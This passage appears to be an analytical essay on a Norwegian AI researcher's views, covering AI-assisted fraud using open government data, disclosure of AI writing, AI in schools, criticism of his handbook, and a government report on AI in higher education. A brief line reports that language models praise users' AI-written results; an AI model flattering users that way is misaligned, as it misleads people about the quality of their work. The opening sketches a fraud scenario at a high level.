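The risk arises when someone combines these pieces of information. Suppose Doffin shows that a municipality has bought software from a firm, the staff directory gives the name and address of someone in accounts, and published letters show how the municipality's managers write. A fraudster can then send her a false invoice for a real contract, with a covering note that sounds like her boss. Goodwin mentions both fake invoices and messages that impersonate a colleague or manager.

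A patient criminal could do all this without AI, as with most of the examples in the university's article, but AI makes it cheaper. Suppose the research and writing take a person three hours and cost 900 kroner, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Each success then costs the fraudster 90,000 kroner, so only large targets are worth the trouble. If a language model does the same work for 3 kroner, each success costs 300 kroner, and even small municipalities and sports clubs become worth targeting. Language models also write fluent Norwegian, which removes an obstacle for criminals abroad.

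The same saving applies to espionage and propaganda. An intelligence service that once had to choose a few hundred people to study can now profile many thousands and adapt its messages to each of them. Goodwin lists eight threats, though some overlap, such as "disinformation and propaganda" and "influence operations". He also mentions AI analysing leaked content, a separate problem that publishing less open data would not solve.

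The university's article describes no case in which someone has attacked Norway in this way. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 showed that people had used the company's Claude models for cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. He was right to expect that people would use AI for such purposes, but it is harder to say how much open data helps them, because a hostile state has other ways to find a bridge.

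Closing the data would also do harm. Companies need Doffin to find contracts to bid for, and journalists use public records to uncover corruption. Foreign intelligence services may also have copied the most useful files already, in which case Norwegians would lose access to files their adversaries still had. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on the kind of data. Competitors and taxpayers have good reason to know who won a contract, but hardly anyone outside a municipality needs the direct phone number of everyone who can approve a payment.

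## How does he want AI used and regulated?

Goodwin thinks it is fine to use AI in everyday life, at least as long as people are honest about it. In August 2026 he told a communications adviser at his own university, the University of Agder, that someone who has had AI polish their language can simply write that they have. Digi.no published the resulting article, and Forskning.no ran it as *Stadig flere lar KI skrive for seg. Bør vi skamme oss?* (2026), with a notice that the university had produced and paid for it.

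In an episode of the podcast *Kunstig intelligens*, Goodwin and his colleague Elisabeth Austad Asser gave traffic-light ratings to uses of AI. Spell-checking and asking AI to find weaknesses in a text you have written yourself got a green light. Having AI summarize an article you should have read got yellow. Letting AI write the first draft of a personal speech got red, and a scientific text got an even deeper red. They thought having AI write an opinion piece was worst of all. "If the language model writes it for you, it is no longer your opinion," Goodwin said.

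These ratings depend partly on honesty, but also on whether people have done the thinking that the occasion calls for. The summary gets a yellow light even though its reader knows where it came from. A speaker who admits that ChatGPT wrote the speech has been honest, but the guests still haven't heard what he thinks. Asser describes this as an unwritten contract between writer and reader. People who listen to a speech expect the speaker to have something sincere to tell them, whereas people who open an instruction manual only want to get the product working.

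Goodwin's verdict on opinion pieces is a little too quick. Ministers sign articles that their advisers have drafted, and voters still hold them to the opinions. Someone who works out an argument and then asks a model to put ten points in order already had the opinion. Goodwin's objection is much stronger when the user supplies only a topic and lets the model pick the side. Many cases fall in between, because people often find out what they think by writing, for example when they can't get a paragraph right and realise that the argument is wrong. Asser similarly worries that we become worse at writing and thinking when language models write for us. She adds that the model will praise the result anyway, which makes it easy to settle for it.

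Writers who follow Goodwin's rule and are honest about using AI will also be at a disadvantage to those who keep quiet, as long as readers think less of a text that carries an AI label. Goodwin says that shame is the wrong response to AI, but it has evidently affected his own punctuation. He likes the long dash but has stopped using it because readers now take it as a sign that AI wrote the text, while Asser refuses to give it up.

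The EU AI Act contains a similar but narrower rule. Organisations and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could print an opinion piece drafted by ChatGPT without a label once an editor had reviewed it, but Goodwin's rule would still require the writer to disclose the use of AI.

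### Where the nail goes

On responsibility, Asser accepts Goodwin's comparison with a hammer, which nobody blames for a crooked house. But she replied that a hammer does not tell the carpenter where the nail should go. A language model has a built-in understanding of the world that its users are unaware of, and it is never quite neutral. The university's article attributes this to the training material, which includes nearly all the text on the internet, with its propaganda and hate speech. Old prejudices in Western culture, such as those about women or people with dark skin, therefore carry over into the models to some extent.

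Suppose a manager uses a model to write reference letters for two equally good employees, and it describes the man as brilliant and the woman as hard-working. Goodwin would say the manager is responsible for both letters because he signs them. But each letter looks fine on its own, and the bias shows only when someone compares them. Telling the manager that he is responsible will not help much if he doesn't know what to look for.

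The comparison also leaves out the toolmaker. If the head flies off a new hammer, the carpenter is right to complain to the manufacturer. The EU AI Act likewise gives some duties to the companies that develop AI systems and others to the organisations that use them. Goodwin was answering a question about people who hand in poor work, so his reply doesn't excuse developers, but the comparison is a poor guide to how a law should divide responsibility.

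### AI in school

Goodwin is sceptical of the Norwegian government's advice to take AI out of school. He points out that ordinary tools such as Google Search and Microsoft Word now include AI, and he asks where people are to learn to use it if not at school.

The advice is narrower than the article's wording suggests. The article refers to "school", but the news item it links to is about *barneskolen*, Norwegian primary school, which covers years 1 to 7. Pupils leave it at about 13 and can learn to use AI in lower secondary school, which is an obvious answer to his question.

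His question is harder to dismiss if it is about which children learn. A ten-year-old whose parents use AI at work will probably get some guidance at home, while another child may have only the chatbot. A school that keeps AI out can't correct that inequality. But instruction in today's tools dates quickly. A pupil who was ten in 2026 will finish upper secondary school around 2035, when the programs will hardly resemble the ones she might have practised on. The ability to tell a good answer from a bad one will last, but it requires some knowledge of the subject.

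The point about Google and Word shows that a complete ban would be hard to define, but a school can allow a search engine and still stop pupils from having a chatbot do their writing exercises. Goodwin has said that primary schools will survive because children learn the basics there. If so, there is a case for letting them learn to write before they have a machine do it for them. Asser is more positive than Goodwin about slowing down now, provided schools add critical thinking to the curriculum at the same time. She calls the ability to think wisely about technology a form of preparedness.

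### The handbook and its critics

His advice for universities has drawn sharper criticism. *Håndbok i kunstig intelligens*, the book in which he calls ChatGPT's intelligence as real as ours, grew out of an eleven-part "AI school" that he wrote for the higher-education newspaper Khrono. Holme and Espeland, the two critics from Kristiania University College, welcome the idea of such a book and praise its solid list of tools, but they complain that Goodwin says a lot about how people can use AI and little about whether they should.

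They start with plagiarism. On page 50 he asks the reader to have ChatGPT write a reflection text, a short piece in which students consider what they have learned. Kristiania sometimes counts such texts toward a grade, and a student who hands in ChatGPT's version risks a cheating case. They write that he hardly discusses when a text stops being the student's own, although cheating cases involving AI have risen sharply.

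Goodwin answered in the same magazine under the headline "Å vise hva KI kan, er ikke å oppfordre til juks" ("Showing what AI can do is not encouraging cheating"). That is a fair reply to the charge about page 50. Asking ChatGPT for a reflection text is cheating only if someone hands it in, and a teacher who tries the exercise may find that the assignment no longer measures anything. The magazine's reviewer was also interested in the practical benefits, judging by a headline about how Goodwin shows that language models can relieve busy students, teachers and researchers.

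But the exercise conflicts with his own traffic lights. A reflection text is among the most personal kinds of academic writing, since its purpose is to make students think about their own work. If a first draft of a wedding speech gets a red light, a first draft of a reflection text should too. Elsewhere in the handbook he suggests uploading a research article to get a summary, which is roughly the use he and Asser rated yellow. Students who turn to the book just before a deadline need that warning next to the instructions.

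Holme and Espeland object to the order of the book for this reason. The chapter on ethics and pitfalls comes last, and the part about losing touch with one's own learning begins on page 317 of 320. The order matters more in a handbook than in a textbook read from cover to cover, because someone who wants help with a dataset will turn to page 70 and stop there.

They have a related worry about research. On pages 116 and 117, he asks readers to find relevant articles, upload them to ChatGPT and have it suggest hypotheses. Experienced researchers can reasonably compare AI's suggestions with their own, because they can see which of the suggestions are trivial or already tested, but a student who has never formed a hypothesis has nothing to compare them with. The handbook is meant for both groups, and the exercise can save researchers time but deprive students of practice.

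### Uploading other people's books

The most serious charge is that the handbook tells readers to break the law. Goodwin suggests uploading research articles, reports and even whole books as PDFs, and on page 190 he recommends putting five to ten articles into NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about documents. On page 130 he writes that he uploaded the handbook itself to ChatGPT, and that a student could do the same with any published course book some weeks before an exam. He calls the copyright problem a "legal challenge", but Holme and Espeland reply that it is a plain breach of Norwegian law.

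Uploading a text cannot be a breach in every case. Goodwin's own manuscript is different from a stranger's textbook, and many researchers publish articles under open licences that let anyone copy them. For other works, Norway's Copyright Act allows people to make single copies of a published work for private use, as long as the purpose is not commercial. That clearly covers a student who photographs a chapter to read on her laptop. Uploading the chapter also puts a copy on a company's servers, which is much less clearly private use. The answer may depend on what the company does with the file and what the student agreed to when she got access to the book. "Legal challenge" is too mild a term for a risk that the reader runs and the author doesn't, but the critics should have argued that uploading is a breach instead of treating the question as settled.

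The same question had already come up in the press. Oskar Westerlin had uploaded pictures of about 300 pages of a book to Anthropic's model Claude, and the newspaper VG reported that this broke the law. Cathrine Sandnes, general secretary of NFFO, the Norwegian association of non-fiction writers and translators, agreed. Goodwin, who is a member of NFFO, defended Westerlin in a piece with Petter Bae Brandtzæg, a professor at the University of Oslo and chief scientist at the research institute SINTEF. In *Nå pågår verdens største bokran* ("The world's biggest book robbery is under way"), Goodwin and Brandtzæg (2026) write that it is perhaps not so strange that Westerlin feels pilloried as a lawbreaker. The newspaper Klassekampen also presented the piece under the heading that Westerlin is not the problem.

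The robbery is presumably the AI companies' use of books to train their models. The difference in scale is enormous. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Someone who thinks authors deserve protection has good reason to address that sort of copying before one man's 300 pages.

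But this argument is about priorities and doesn't settle whether Westerlin broke the law. The two kinds of copying can also overlap. When a user uploads a book to ask questions about it, the model works from the text during that conversation and its neural network doesn't change. If the company later trains on the conversation, the text helps to change the network, and the user has added a book to the collection that the authors are angry about. Some services train on what ordinary users upload unless they switch this off, a setting that a handbook could explain in two sentences.

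Goodwin has interests on both sides. He is an author, so he loses if companies take books without paying. He also wrote a guide that recommends uploading books, which gives him a reason to think individual users are not the problem.

The charge about personal data is easier to judge, and here the critics are right. The handbook encourages readers to let AI analyse datasets and surveys, but according to Holme and Espeland, the section on this on page 70 does not mention the law on personal data. That law is irrelevant to a table of rainfall, but it matters for a survey in which employees describe their health. Deleting the names may not be enough, because colleagues will recognise the answers of the only 61-year-old woman from the accounts department. Researchers need a legal basis for sharing such material with a company, and usually an agreement about what the company may do with it. Goodwin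 could have reminded readers of this in a few lines.

### What the government's committee recommends

On 6 November 2026, two days after the criticism of the handbook appeared, the committee led by Anders Malthe-Sørenssen gave the government its report on AI in higher education, NOU 2026: 14. An NOU is an official Norwegian report that advises the government, so its recommendations are not law. This one is now out for consultation. The government appointed the committee in March 2025, and Malthe-Sørenssen said AI's rapid development while the committee worked had made the job challenging.

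The committee wants universities to use more supervised exams and phase out short home exams, according to *Kritisk å få opp KI-kompetansen blant ansatte i universitetene* (Bergflødt, 2026). Goodwin, by contrast, predicts that exams will disappear. He and the government seem to agree that university staff need to know more about AI. Eileen Fugelsnes, the minister for research and higher education, called improving their competence critical, and Goodwin's handbook is written partly for them.

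The committee had set out its test for good use a year earlier, in Utvalget om KI i høyere utdanning's *Foreløpige vurderinger* (2025). The purposes of higher education, above all learning, decide which uses of AI are suitable. This is stricter than Goodwin's honesty rule, since a student who writes "ChatGPT did the analysis" at the top of an assignment is honest but may have learned nothing. The committee's test is closer to his traffic lights, and closer still to what his critics at Kristiania found lacking in the handbook. In the same note, the committee argues that courses must change to stay relevant to working life, but admits that nobody knows enough to foresee how AI will change each profession. So its test gives no general reason to keep AI out of teaching. A course for future programmers would fail the test if it ignored AI tools.

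Universities can't rely on honesty alone when grades are at stake, but software that claims to recognise AI text is a poor substitute. Oksholen (2026), in *KI-detektorer er ikke veien å gå*, reported the case against such software on the day the committee delivered its report. A detector may flag a student who did all the thinking and used AI to improve the text, but miss one who let AI do all the intellectual work and rewrote the result just enough to escape detection. Even a detector that always identified AI wording correctly would misjudge both students. Goodwin's rule, a green light for language help and a red light for AI drafts, is better, but a teacher who has only the finished text can't tell whether a student followed it. Supervised exams avoid this problem, but they can't test work that takes weeks.

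The committee wants universities to write a ban on AI grading into their contracts with examiners, mainly to stop hidden use. Forskerforum reports that Gunnar Rye Bergersen, one of the Oslo researchers who laughed at the proposal, asked whether someone was supposed to check examiners' computers regularly. Without such checks, the ban will mostly restrain conscientious examiners and give the others more reason to hide their use. Goodwin's approach would be to have examiners disclose when they use AI. That would bring the practice into the open, but students who fail also need to know why, and disclosure alone doesn't tell them.

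The report cites evidence that such grading can go wrong. In two trials, AI systems avoided both the top and the bottom of the scale. Bergersen's colleague Stefan Schauber proposes a more modest use, in which the examiner sets the grade and someone checks it again if AI disagrees about whether the student should fail. This would help students who have failed unfairly. But a system that rarely gives the lowest grade will also rarely flag a student who passed but should have failed, and in Schauber's field, medicine, that is the more dangerous mistake. The committee is open to research on AI as a quality check in the long run. The EU AI Act classifies systems that evaluate what students have learned as high-risk and permits them under strict conditions, so the committee's proposed ban goes further.

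### Research without the journals

Goodwin thinks traditional journals are becoming less relevant, according to Nyborg (2026). Nyborg's article, *Nyskapende KI-forskning publiseres uten kontroll*, describes how AI researchers increasingly publish on platforms where nobody reviews the work first. A research director fears this will spread misinformation.

Goodwin's description of AI research is hard to dispute. Journal review can take a year, and by then few people may still use the language model that a study examined. Other specialists can test a new method as soon as its code is public, and they often find faults faster than two or three anonymous reviewers would. But readers outside the field, such as journalists and civil servants, can't test anything themselves, and when papers skip review they lose the journal's name as a rough guide to what they can trust. Labelling a paper as unreviewed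 would be in the spirit of Goodwin's honesty rule, but it would not tell these readers whether the paper is right. Few of them would notice the mistaken emission ratios in the CaiRL paper, for instance.
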